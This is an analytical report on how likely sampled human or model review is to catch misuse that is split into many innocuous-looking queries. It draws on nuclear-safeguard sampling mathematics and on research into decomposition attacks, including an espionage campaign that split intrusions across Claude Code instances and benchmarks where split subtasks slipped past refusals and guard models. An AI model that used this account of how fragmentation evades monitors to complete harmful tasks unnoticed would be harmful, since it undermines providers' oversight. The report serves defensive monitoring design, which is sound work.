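# Detection probability when sampled review meets misuse split across many queries

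## Sampled review and tasks split into many queries

Companies that offer large language models usually check queries for signs of misuse at two levels. An automatic screen scores every query at very low cost. A large model or a trained person also reviews some queries carefully, along with their context. Review costs too much to apply to every query, so the provider may select a random sample, the queries with the highest scores, or some mixture.

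How the provider selects queries for review matters a great deal when someone spreads a harmful task over many queries that each look like ordinary work. It matters less when a single query reveals the whole purpose, because the screen has a good chance of catching that query. The queries that serve one split task make up a campaign, whichever conversations or accounts they come from, and each one is a fragment. A campaign can go undetected because the provider reviews none of its fragments, or because a reviewer reads one and finds nothing wrong with it. Auditors and nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they decide how many items to check from a stock too large to check in full, and much of their arithmetic applies here.

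### How a task splits

Suppose a newspaper runs a treasure hunt, and the provider of an AI assistant agrees that the assistant will refuse to name the town where the prize is hidden. The clues are that the town has a river port, a church built before 1400 and a railway station that closed in 1964. A contestant asks the assistant for a list of river ports, then asks in a second conversation for towns with very old churches, and in a third for stations that closed in 1964. These are ordinary reference questions, and the assistant answers them. The contestant then compares the lists and finds the one town that appears on all of them. The contestant never asked the assistant to name the town, and the provider could not see the lists being compared.

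*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this splitting formally. A user with a harmful intent *h* splits it into sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single one does. The harmful tasks in the paper's test set have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. Under this definition, a sub-request that accomplishes nothing harmful alone may still look odd to a reviewer, and any chance of catching a campaign from a single sub-request depends on that.

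In 2023 David Glukhov and co-authors argued that refusals and censorship can't guarantee safety, because a user can break some malicious tasks into harmless parts and have a single censored model solve each part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended the argument to several models at once. In their experiments a strong model with thorough refusal training did the difficult, harmless parts of a task, and a weaker model with little such training did the easy, harmful parts. On one coding task the best-known pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone got much above 3%. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, introduced the name "decomposition attack" and measured how much a questioner could learn from answers that were each permissible. Because attackers can combine models, as Jones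 and colleagues showed, parts of a task may go to other companies' models. A provider can sample only the fragments that reach its own service, so the number of fragments in a campaign, *n*, must count only those.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This software divided network intrusions into separate technical tasks, gave them to different instances of the model and combined the results across sessions. Each task, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms testing defences. They targeted roughly 30 organisations,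 and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which at its peak ran to thousands of requests, several per second. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stitching evidence together across separate agent sessions, and presents a monitor that attempts to do the same automatically across accounts. Anthropic's account fits that interpretation but leaves open whether any single request would have exposed the operation to a reviewer who knew nothing of the others.

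Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In separate work on cyber misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its own investigators had identified them. Counts like these leave out misuse that went undetected, so a provider cannot calculate its detection rate from its list of bans. It has to estimate the rate from what it knows about its sampling and its reviewers.

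### Why providers review only a sample

The main constraint is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a second language model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. The paper tests a cheaper alternative on queries related to cyberattacks. This is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal numerical states the main model already computes. The best probes performed about as well as the language-model classifiers in the comparison, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A provider can therefore easily afford to screen every interaction with a probe, but will think hard before paying for a language model to review them all.

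Companies' actual spending lies between those extremes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the classifiers that detect and block bioweapon-related outputs account for "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. Inference is the computation used to answer queries, as opposed to training the model. The figure is first-hand, but it covers only one kind of harm and some of the company's models, not all of Anthropic's spending on monitoring. OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches went to safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy and applies it to the content at hand. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of 23% for an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which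 they have since cut sharply by sending only suspicious exchanges to the stage that uses more compute. The percentages have different bases and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that careful checking takes a noticeable share of the budget even where companies ration it.

OpenAI also says its reasoning model takes too much time and computation to run easily on all platform content, so in areas such as biology and self-harm it first uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger model will examine. These figures exclude human reviewers. If a person needed five minutes per query, 10,000 reviews would take about 830 hours, a day's work for roughly a hundred people. A million reviews would take ten thousand people the same day.

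### The basic quantities

Recall is the share of what a check should catch that it does catch. It depends on which check is being measured and which unit is being counted. Screen recall is the share of fragments that the screen flags. Review recall, *r*, is the share of reviewed fragments that the review recognises as part of misuse. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 work on distributed attacks, count by campaign instead, and treat a campaign as recalled once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. A check can therefore have low recall per fragment but high recall per campaign, if the campaign gives it enough chances.

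The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a check flags. Since almost all traffic is benign, even a low rate produces many false flags. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a false-positive rate of up to 10% of benign conversations, which is workable for a benchmark. If a screen flagged 10% of a million benign queries a day, a provider that could review 10,000 a day would face 100,000 flags a day and would again have to choose which ones to review.

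The sampling rate, *s*, is the probability that a given query goes to review. Under purely random selection, it is the number of reviews divided by the number of queries. The detection probability, *D*, is the chance that at least one review exposes the campaign. Providers ultimately want to know *D*, which describes the whole campaign, whereas *s* and *r* describe a single fragment.

### Selection, recognition and timing

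A provider stops a campaign only if it selects a fragment for review, the reviewer recognises the fragment as part of the campaign, and the provider responds before the harm occurs. A figure for one of these steps is easily misquoted as if it covered the others.

Whether a query is selected for review depends on the review budget and the selection rule, not on the reviewer's skill. A provider that reviews a random 1% of its queries leaves, on average, 99% of fragments unread, even if its reviewers never make a mistake.

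Recognition depends on the reviewer and on how much the reviewer can see. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments were significantly harder to classify than jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering an openly harmful request. This implies a low *r*, but even a low *r* can lead to detection when a campaign offers many chances. The paper goes further than its measurements support when it calls detection at the level of individual prompts impossible, and it argues that a defender must keep a memory of each user's past queries. If *r* really were zero for single queries, sampling them one by one would not help, and the provider could only gain by showing reviewers more context.

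Ordinary evaluation tends to ignore when a monitor raises its flag, so Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark around timing. For each harmful transcript they mark a harm window, which opens when the AI agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68. A monitor that first raises a flag at message 71 would get full credit under a conventional score, even though the data is already gone. They therefore split recall into early, timely and late flags, and count only timely flags as success. Across 17 monitor configurations, the best monitors gave the harmful transcript the higher score in about 95% of pairs that matched a harmful decomposition transcript with a benign one, but every configuration did poorly at placing its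 first flag inside the window. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the agents' side of these transcripts and simulated their tools, and because each attack sits within one conversation. Fragments scattered over several accounts would presumably be harder to catch in time.

Sampled review adds delays of its own. A selected query may wait in a queue, and OpenAI notes that it sometimes runs its safety reasoning asynchronously, so the user gets an answer without waiting for the check. In the espionage case, Anthropic recognised the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. *D*, as defined above, includes such late discoveries, so the chance of stopping a campaign in time is at most *D* and usually lower.

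### A running example

Later sections use one set of numbers to compare different ways of spending a review budget. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual provider. The calculations are original to this report and don't appear in any of the works named here.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per day | | 1,000,000 |
| Reviews per day (the review budget) | | 10,000 |
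| Sampling rate under random selection | *s* | 0.01 |
| Fragments in the campaign | *n* | 20 |
| Review recall, unless stated otherwise | *r* | 0.5 |

If reviewing a query takes about as much compute as answering it, as the estimate by Kramár and colleagues roughly implies for a reviewing model of similar capability, the budget of 10,000 reviews adds only about 1% to the day's compute. A campaign of 20 fragments is longer than most of the single-conversation tasks in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, but far shorter than the espionage case, which involved thousands of requests. The least certain number is *r*. A value of one half is on the high side if fragments look as ordinary as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues believe, but it may be too low for a reviewer who can see the rest of an account's activity.

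The chance that a single fragment is selected and then recognised is *s* × *r* = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. Over the whole campaign, the provider can expect to review 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 fragments and recognise 0.1, which means reviewing on average one fragment for every five such campaigns and recognising one for every ten. These averages are the same whether the 20 fragments arrive within an hour or over a month, as long as each faces the same 1% rate. If they all arrive on one day, they make up 0.002% of that day's traffic, and the 10,000 queries that reviewers read will usually contain none of them.

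## Uniform random sampling and the number of fragments

The simplest way to use a review budget is to pick queries uniformly at random. Suppose for now that a reviewer recognises every fragment they read, so *r* = 1. The provider then misses a campaign only if the sample contains none of its fragments. Real reviewers will do worse, so the figures below are upper limits for this kind of sampling.

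### The basic formula

Imagine that the provider draws lots for each query separately and selects it with probability *s*. A single fragment escapes selection with probability 1 − *s*. Since the draws are independent, two fragments both escape with probability (1 − *s*)², and all *n* escape with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. In every other case the provider reviews at least one fragment and detects the campaign, so

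*D* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

The contestant in the treasure hunt sent three queries. If the provider samples 1% of its traffic, its chance of reviewing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. Longer campaigns are much easier to catch:

| Fragments (*n*) | Average number reviewed (*sn*) | Detection probability (*D*) at *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 18.2% |
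| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 95.1% |

The provider detects about 18 of every hundred campaigns of 20 fragments. This detection probability of 0.18 is lower than the average number of fragments reviewed per campaign, 0.2, because in about 1.7% of campaigns the provider reviews two or more fragments, and the extra ones add nothing to detection. For the same reason, *D* is never higher than *sn*. The two are close when *sn* is small, but at *n* = 100 the provider reviews an average of one fragment per campaign and still misses more than a third of campaigns.

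Under these assumptions, splitting a task makes it easier to detect, because each extra fragment is another query that might go to review. Splitting can help a misuser only by making the fragments harder to recognise, which the assumption of a perfect reviewer rules out.

### Drawing a fixed number of reviews

A provider with a fixed budget doesn't draw lots for each query. It takes exactly *m* reviews from the *N* queries of the day and never reviews the same query twice. The exact detection probability then comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite stock:

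*D* = 1 − [(*N* − *m*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *m* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Each fragment contributes one factor. The first factor is the chance that a given fragment is among the *N* − *m* unreviewed queries. If it is, *N* − *m* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 queries are unreviewed, so the second factor is (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before it because every fragment that escapes review takes up one of the unreviewed places. The exact *D* is therefore slightly higher than the simple formula gives with *s* = *m*/*N*.

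With a million queries, 10,000 reviews and 20 fragments, the exact and simple formulas differ by less than 0.0002 percentage points. The difference is larger when there are few queries. If a specialist service handled 200 queries a day, reviewed 20 of them and received a campaign of 20 fragments, the exact probability would be 89.1%, against 87.8% from the simple formula. The exact probability reaches 100% once the provider reviews more than *N* − *n* queries, because too few remain unreviewed to hold the whole campaign.

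If the campaign runs over several days, each day has its own draw, and the provider multiplies the daily chances of a miss to get the overall chance. Spreading the fragments over several days brings the exact result even closer to that of the simple formula, and with one fragment a day the two are identical. A large provider can safely use the simple formula if it samples from all its traffic, but not if it reviews a fixed number of queries from each account, because *N* may then be small.

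Another common approximation is *D* ≈ 1 − e^(−*sn*), which holds because 1 − *s* is close to e^(−*s*) when *s* is small. At low sampling rates, detection therefore depends almost entirely on the product *sn*, so doubling the sampling rate has about the same effect as doubling the number of fragments. When traffic is large, the same expression describes a less efficient procedure in which the provider returns each query to the pool after review and may review it again. These repeat reviews make a negligible difference at a 1% rate, where the approximation gives 18.1% for 20 fragments and the correct figure is 18.2%. At *s* = 50% and *n* = 5, the approximation gives 91.8% and the correct figure is 96.9%. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), which deals with batch testing under the European Measuring Instruments Directive, likewise notes that finite-size corrections become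 noticeable when a batch is not much larger than the sample.

### The sampling rate needed for a target

Solving the basic formula for *s* gives the sampling rate that a provider needs to reach a chosen detection probability:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *D*)^(1/*n*)

For a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 20 fragments, the chance of missing them all, (1 − *s*)^20, has to be 5%. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so *s* has to be 13.9%. With a million queries a day, that means about 139,000 reviews a day, nearly fourteen times the budget in the running example.

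| Target *D* | *n* = 5 | *n* = 20 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 0.69% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 36.9% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 45.1% | 13.9% | 3.0% | 0.99% |

For long campaigns, the sampling rate needed for 95% detection is roughly 3/*n*, so the provider has to review an average of three fragments per campaign. For a campaign of 20 fragments, raising *D* from 50% to 95% takes about four times as many reviews.

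The number of reviews needed to catch a campaign grows with the provider's traffic, because the campaign has a fixed number of fragments and their share of the total shrinks as other traffic grows. A sample of fixed size can work for a population of any size when the question concerns a fixed share of the population, as in opinion polls. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (Wendelberger, 2015) calculates how many items Los Alamos National Laboratory must check to have a 95% chance of finding a defect if 3% of its items are defective. The answer is 63 items from a stock of 100, and 99 from a stock of either 15,000 or ten million. In contrast, if the provider's traffic doubled to two million queries a day, the provider would need about 278,000 reviews a day to keep a 95% chance of catching at least one of the same 20 fragments.

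### The same calculation in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. A facility may hold thousands of containers, each with a declared content, and the inspectors can only measure some of them. A state that wanted to hide a diversion could remove material from several containers and leave the records unchanged. The only way to discover this is to measure one of the containers concerned. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the basic formula for the number of items to check, which in the notation used here is

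*m* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)), rounded up

*N* is the number of items in the stock, *b* is the accepted chance of a miss, and *d* is the smallest number of falsified items that would yield a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium). Dividing both sides by *N* gives the sampling rate, *m*/*N* = 1 − *b*^(1/*d*), which is the inverted formula above with *d* in place of *n* and *b* in place of 1 − *D*. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, start from the same equation, written as the share of items left unchecked.

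The agency's 1982 technical manual (IAEA, 1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. Diverting 8 kg would mean emptying 21.3 containers, or 22 in practice. For a 5% chance of a miss, the formula gives a sample of 46, about 13% of the stock. (The manual uses the unrounded 21.3 and gets 48.) This is close to the 13.9% that a provider would need for 20 fragments, because the problem is almost the same. In another example, inspectors want to detect the diversion of 1,500 kg of uranium from 12,000 items of 20 kg each. Here *d* is 75, and a sample of 470 items, or 3.9%, is enough.

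The IAEA formula approximates the exact hypergeometric calculation. Krieger and Burr (2016) compared the two in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, as part of the agency's review of its statistical methods. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact method gave either the same sample size or one smaller by at most three items. For the 360 containers it gives 45, one fewer than the formula. The formula therefore never gave too small a sample in these cases, but Krieger and Burr think the exact method's small reduction is worthwhile where measurements are expensive. For a provider that reviews thousands of queries a day, a difference of three is trivial.

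In a later paper with the same title as his 2015 work, Wendelberger (2022) warned that some other approximations in use underestimate the sample needed. An example in the earlier paper shows one way this can happen. A stock of 78 items with a 3% defect rate has 2.34 defective items on average, and putting 2.34 into the exact formula gives a sample of 56. The correct answer is 58, because a real stock has either two or three defective items and the sample has to allow for both. A provider avoids this error by planning for a whole number of fragments.

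The IAEA formula also assumes that measurement error is negligible, so that an inspector who checks a falsified item will notice the falsification. According to the glossary, the achieved detection probability depends on both the probability of selecting such an item and the probability of identifying it, so it may fall below the planned one. Krieger and Burr tested the selection arithmetic, but not how well people recognise what they have selected. Recognition is probably the larger uncertainty for reviewers of language-model traffic.

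The agency commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. If a provider reviews 1% of its queries and its reviewers are perfect, its probability of detecting a campaign of 20 fragments is just below the low level.

### The fewest fragments that complete a task

Inspectors don't know how many containers a state might falsify, so they plan for the smallest number that would be enough. If the state falsifies more, they are more likely to find one. A provider can plan the same way. Its counterpart of *d* is the smallest number of fragments, sent to its own service, that would complete the harmful task without any single fragment revealing it. If that number is 20, every completed campaign has at least 20 fragments, and the detection probability at a 1% sampling rate is at least 18.2%.

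The number of fragments is hard to establish in practice. No one has fixed how much of a task a single answer can carry, whereas the amount of plutonium in a container is a physical fact and the significant quantity is an agreed figure. A more capable model may cover in one answer what used to take three, leaving fewer fragments to sample. The sub-request counts in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues offer some guidance, but they describe how one set of test tasks was built, not the minimum each task requires. At a 1% review rate, the detection probability would be 3.0% for the shortest of those tasks (three sub-requests), 6.8% at the median (seven) and 12.2% for the longest (thirteen). To catch a seven-fragment task 95% of the time, the provider would have to review 35% of its traffic.

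Fragments also differ in importance. The IAEA's plans assume that all the items in a group contain the same amount of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) sets out to examine that assumption. If some containers hold more than the average, a state could reach its goal by emptying fewer of them, and the inspectors' sample would be too small. This problem is probably worse for queries, because one answer may supply the hardest step of a task while ten others give details found in textbooks. A provider that treats all eleven as equal will overestimate its chance of catching a campaign that needs only the valuable ones. A cautious provider would therefore plan for a small *d* and should expect a low *D* from uniform sampling alone.

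### Waiting time and review delay

The formula so far assumes that the campaign is finished before review begins. But fragments arrive one after another, and an early catch is more useful than a late one. The probability that the first fragment selected is at position *k* is (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *s*, because the *k* − 1 fragments before it must all have escaped selection. This is the geometric distribution, with mean 1/*s*. At a 1% sampling rate, someone who kept sending fragments indefinitely would send an average of 100 up to and including the first one selected. At 10%, the average is ten.

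At a 1% sampling rate, half of all campaigns that continued indefinitely would have a fragment selected by the 69th, while a minority would go several hundred fragments without a selection. A campaign of 20 fragments usually ends before the provider selects any. When the provider does select one, the first selection falls on average at about the tenth fragment, when the task is half done. A campaign that has escaped selection 50 times still faces a 1% chance on its next query.

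The reviewer also needs time to reach a verdict. Suppose the verdict on a fragment arrives only after the user has sent *L* more. To stop the campaign before it is complete, the provider must select one of the first *n* − *L* fragments, because a verdict on any later one comes too late. The probability of detection in time is therefore about

1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *L*)

and it is zero if *L* is as large as *n*. The result is approximate because real delays vary from one review to the next. For a campaign of 20 fragments:

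| Sampling rate | No delay | *L* = 5 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 65.1% | 41.0% |
| 13.9% | 95.0% | 89.4% | 77.6% | 52.7% |

At a 10% sampling rate, a delay of ten fragments reduces the chance of a timely catch from 88% to 65%. A provider that reviewed only 5.1% of its queries but reached its verdicts immediately would have the same 65% chance, so removing the delay helps almost as much as doubling the number of reviews. At low sampling rates the loss is roughly proportional to *L*/*n*, which is why a delay of half the campaign cuts the chance at a 1% sampling rate almost in half.

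Because *L* counts fragments, the effect of a queue depends on how fast the fragments arrive. If someone sends 20 fragments over a month, one every day and a half, waiting a day for a verdict makes almost no difference. If an automated campaign sends two requests a second, a provider that samples 1% will select its first fragment in less than a minute on average, but the campaign will send another 7,200 requests if the verdict takes an hour. More reviews would help catch slow campaigns, which escape mainly because the provider never selects them. Fast campaigns escape mainly because the verdict comes too late, so they call for faster verdicts or a rule that holds back further answers on an account while a review is pending.

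### The value of a late catch

Catching misuse after the last answer has gone out doesn't stop the user from completing the task, because the provider can't take the answer back. By then the treasure-hunt contestant has all three lists, and banning the account won't remove the town's name from the contestant's notes.

It may still prevent the harm, because completing the queries and carrying out the plan are often separate steps. Nuclear safeguards make this distinction explicit. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to turn diverted plutonium metal into the metal parts of a weapon, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Under the agency's standard criteria, these times determine how quickly it must detect a diversion. A provider could set review deadlines on the same principle, with the shortest for tasks where an answer is usable immediately.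 Stolen passwords, for example, can do damage within minutes, whereas instructions that require equipment and practice leave more time to warn the authorities or the intended victim.

A late catch also gives investigators a starting point. From one recognised fragment, they can search the account's earlier queries and look for related accounts, as Anthropic's investigators did in the espionage case. They can ban the accounts, which forces the user to start again, and use the fragments they find to improve the screen. The prospect of being caught may also deter some people. The IAEA counts deterrence among the aims of its safeguards and expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect, but calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable". A provider has no better way to measure deterrence. It would do well to report timely and late catches separately.

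## Reviews that miss fragments or flag benign users

Real reviewers sometimes see nothing wrong with a fragment of a misuse campaign, and sometimes flag a query from someone who meant no harm. Missed fragments lower the chance of catching a campaign, and the loss may grow as someone splits a task more finely. False flags build up over a benign user's queries just as detections build up over a campaign.

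### Adding review recall to the formula

With imperfect reviewers, each fragment exposes the campaign with probability *sr* instead of *s*, and passes unnoticed with probability 1 − *sr*. If the outcomes for different fragments are independent,

*D* = 1 − (1 − *sr*)ⁿ

In nuclear safeguards, *s* and *r* correspond to the selection probability and the identification probability. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) estimates both together by simulating many random draws and measurements.

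In the running example, with a 1% sampling rate and 20 fragments, a recall of 0.5 gives a detection probability of 9.5%, about half the 18.2% that perfect reviewers would achieve. A recall of 0.1 gives 2.0%. Since only the product of sampling rate and recall, *sr*, matters, a provider that reviewed all its traffic with a recall of 1% would have the same detection probability as one that reviewed 1% of it perfectly.

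The sampling rate needed for a target *D* is the earlier rate divided by the reviewers' recall, *r*. To catch 95% of campaigns of 20 fragments, perfect reviewers have to read 13.9% of traffic, and reviewers with 50% recall have to read 27.8%. If recall is below 13.9%, even reading all traffic is not enough to reach the target.

The formula is optimistic because it treats a reviewer's mistakes as independent. Suppose reviewers recognise every fragment of half of all campaigns and no fragment of the other half, so that average recall is again 0.5. At a 1% sampling rate, the provider catches 9.1% of campaigns, close to the formula's 9.5%. At a 27.8% sampling rate, the formula gives 95%, but the provider catches just under 50%, because reading more queries doesn't help reviewers catch campaigns they can't recognise.

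Differences in recall between the fragments of a single campaign are less of a problem. At low sampling rates, *D* depends on the sum of the fragments' recalls, so one fragment with a recall of 0.9 adds as much to the chance of detection as ninety fragments with a recall of 0.01.

### When splitting helps the reviewer

Smaller fragments usually contain less evidence. If the treasure-hunt contestant put all three clues into one question, a reviewer who knew the clues would recognise it at once, but the same reviewer would see nothing suspicious in a request for a list of river ports. Recall therefore depends on how many fragments the task is split into, and *r*(*n*) is the recall for a single fragment when there are *n* of them.

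When *sr* is small, *D* is approximately 1 − e^(−*s* × *n* × *r*(*n*)). For a fixed sampling rate, detection therefore depends on *n* × *r*(*n*), the expected number of fragments that reviewers would recognise if they read the whole campaign. Splitting the campaign into more fragments raises the chance of detection if recall, *r*(*n*), falls more slowly than 1/*n*, and lowers it if recall falls faster. If doubling the number of fragments exactly halved recall, the chance of detection would stay about the same.

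The recalls in this table are invented to show both cases:

| Fragments (*n*) | Recall *r*(*n*) | *n* × *r*(*n*) | *D* at *s* = 1% | *D* at *s* = 10% | *D* at *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 22.6% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 87.8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |

At a 10% sampling rate, splitting misuse across five queries instead of one raises detection from 9.0% to 22.6%, because there are five times as many fragments to catch and recall falls by less than half. Splitting it across 20 queries lowers detection to 18.2%, because there are four times as many fragments as with five queries but recall is only one-fifth as high. At 100 fragments, detection is 9.5%, close to the rate for a single query.

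The criterion holds only for small *sr*, as the last column shows. At low sampling rates, a campaign of 100 fragments is slightly easier to catch than a single open request. If the provider reviews everything, it catches the open request 90% of the time but the 100 fragments only 63%. A provider that tests its reviewers on complete campaigns may therefore conclude that splitting defeats them, even where splitting would slightly raise the chance of detection under sampled review.

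### Detecting fragments one query at a time

In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues tested how well a detector can recognise individual fragments. They began with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which leading models almost never refuse to answer. They had a language model rewrite these questions to be more harmful, then kept the rewritten questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. They then split questions from both sets into sub-queries, labelling sub-queries from the original WMDP questions safe and sub-queries from the rewritten questions unsafe. The detector had to tell which set each sub-query came from.

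The detector's reported metric is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each query a score and flags those above a threshold chosen by its operator. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and the curve plots one against the other across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe query scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

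Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, reached an AUC of 0.60 on the split queries and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned it on a fifth of the safe and unsafe prompts, it reached 0.76 and 0.89. The fine-tuning gave the defender an advantage, since a provider will rarely have training examples made by the same method as the campaign it is looking for. However, the task was harder in another way because the safe queries also came from questions about hazardous subjects, whereas a real service could rule out most traffic by topic alone.

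An AUC doesn't give a value for *r*, because recall depends on the threshold. For example, a detector that recognises 52% of unsafe queries with certainty and ranks the rest at random has an AUC of 0.76. A detector whose scores for safe and unsafe queries form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with centres about one standard deviation apart, has the same AUC. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of safe queries, the first detector has a recall of 52% and the second has a recall of about 2%. In the running example, the first would catch 9.9% of campaigns and the second 0.4%.

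The experiment doesn't give *r*(*n*) either, because the paper doesn't break down its AUCs by the number of sub-queries. It does report that finer splits produce queries that look more benign, based on a plot of another model's internal states. This suggests that *r*(*n*) falls, but doesn't show whether it falls faster than 1/*n*. The detector was a small model of the kind a provider might use as a screen, so a stronger reviewer might do better. The paper's other detection experiment, which keeps a memory of each user's most suspicious queries, concerns recall per user.

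### Refusals as a stand-in for recall

The same paper also provides less direct evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3% of the harmful questions when asked directly, but 42.0% of the sub-queries. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions and 48.3% of the sub-queries. Both models still refused more than half of the sub-queries. If a refusal counts as recognition, *r* fell from nearly 1 to a little over 0.5, so a task split into just two sub-queries would already produce more refusals on average than the original question. By this measure, splitting made the misuse easier to notice under light sampling.

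More recent results suggest the opposite. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful office and software tasks, such as falsifying audit records, and used a language model to split them into 1,522 subtasks, about six per task. They gave the subtasks to AI agents one at a time and cleared the conversation history in between. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but when the tasks were split, those six refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them.

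If refusals of different subtasks are independent, these figures imply that the six agents refused roughly 1% to 3% of subtasks. The average number of refusals per task, which corresponds to *n* × *r*(*n*), fell from about 0.9 to between 0.06 and 0.18. Recall in this case fell much faster than 1/*n*, so splitting greatly reduced the chance of being noticed at any sampling rate.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks so that each subtask would look benign, which probably explains much of the difference. They also ran three agents on MT-AgentRisk, an existing benchmark whose tasks were not designed this way. On that benchmark, GPT-5-mini refused 46.0% of whole tasks and 24.4% of split ones, a much smaller drop. Newer agents may also be better at recognising fragments. On the purpose-built tasks, GPT-5 refused 23 of the 253 split tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 42, though each figure comes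 from a single run.

Refusals are an imperfect stand-in for review because an agent may decline a biology question for its subject alone, without suspecting a campaign, and may carry out a request that a trained reviewer would question. Kothamasu and colleagues also showed the subtasks to three guard models, small classifiers like Llama Guard, which labelled about 97% of them benign. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with the guards at least 94% of the time, so human reviewers who saw each subtask alone might not have done much better. The remaining 3% would be the guards' recall if they never flagged ordinary office work, but if they also flagged 3% of that work, their flags would not help distinguish misuse from ordinary work.

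*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much. The paper studies backdoors (hidden malicious functions) whose parts are spread over several cooperating agents, and controls how much evidence is visible before the parts come together. Monitors that looked at one step at a time still worked when the parts contained suspicious traces. Once every part looked benign, the monitors scored attack fragments almost the same as real benign output, and detection fell to chance. Recall therefore depends on what evidence each piece still contains, which the number of pieces only roughly indicates.

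In their 2026 work on distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues report that spreading an attack over several accounts can more than double the number of actions before detection. If each action had the same independent chance of being recognized, that would mean recall per action had fallen by more than half. But they compare one account with several and don't vary the number of fragments for a fixed task.

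A search of work published up to October 2026 found no direct measurement of recall against the number of fragments. Kothamasu and colleagues sort their results by the number of subtasks, but warn that the groups contain different tasks and that two groups contain only one task each. A provider could measure *r*(*n*) by splitting the same test tasks into different numbers of parts, such as two, five and 20, mixing the parts with ordinary queries and giving them to reviewers who don't know which are which. It would have to hold the false-positive rate constant, since reviewers who flag more of everything will also recognise more fragments. Measuring a low recall also takes many trials. If *r* is 1%, reviewers would recognise only about ten of 1,000 fragments, and chance alone could easily make that six or 14.

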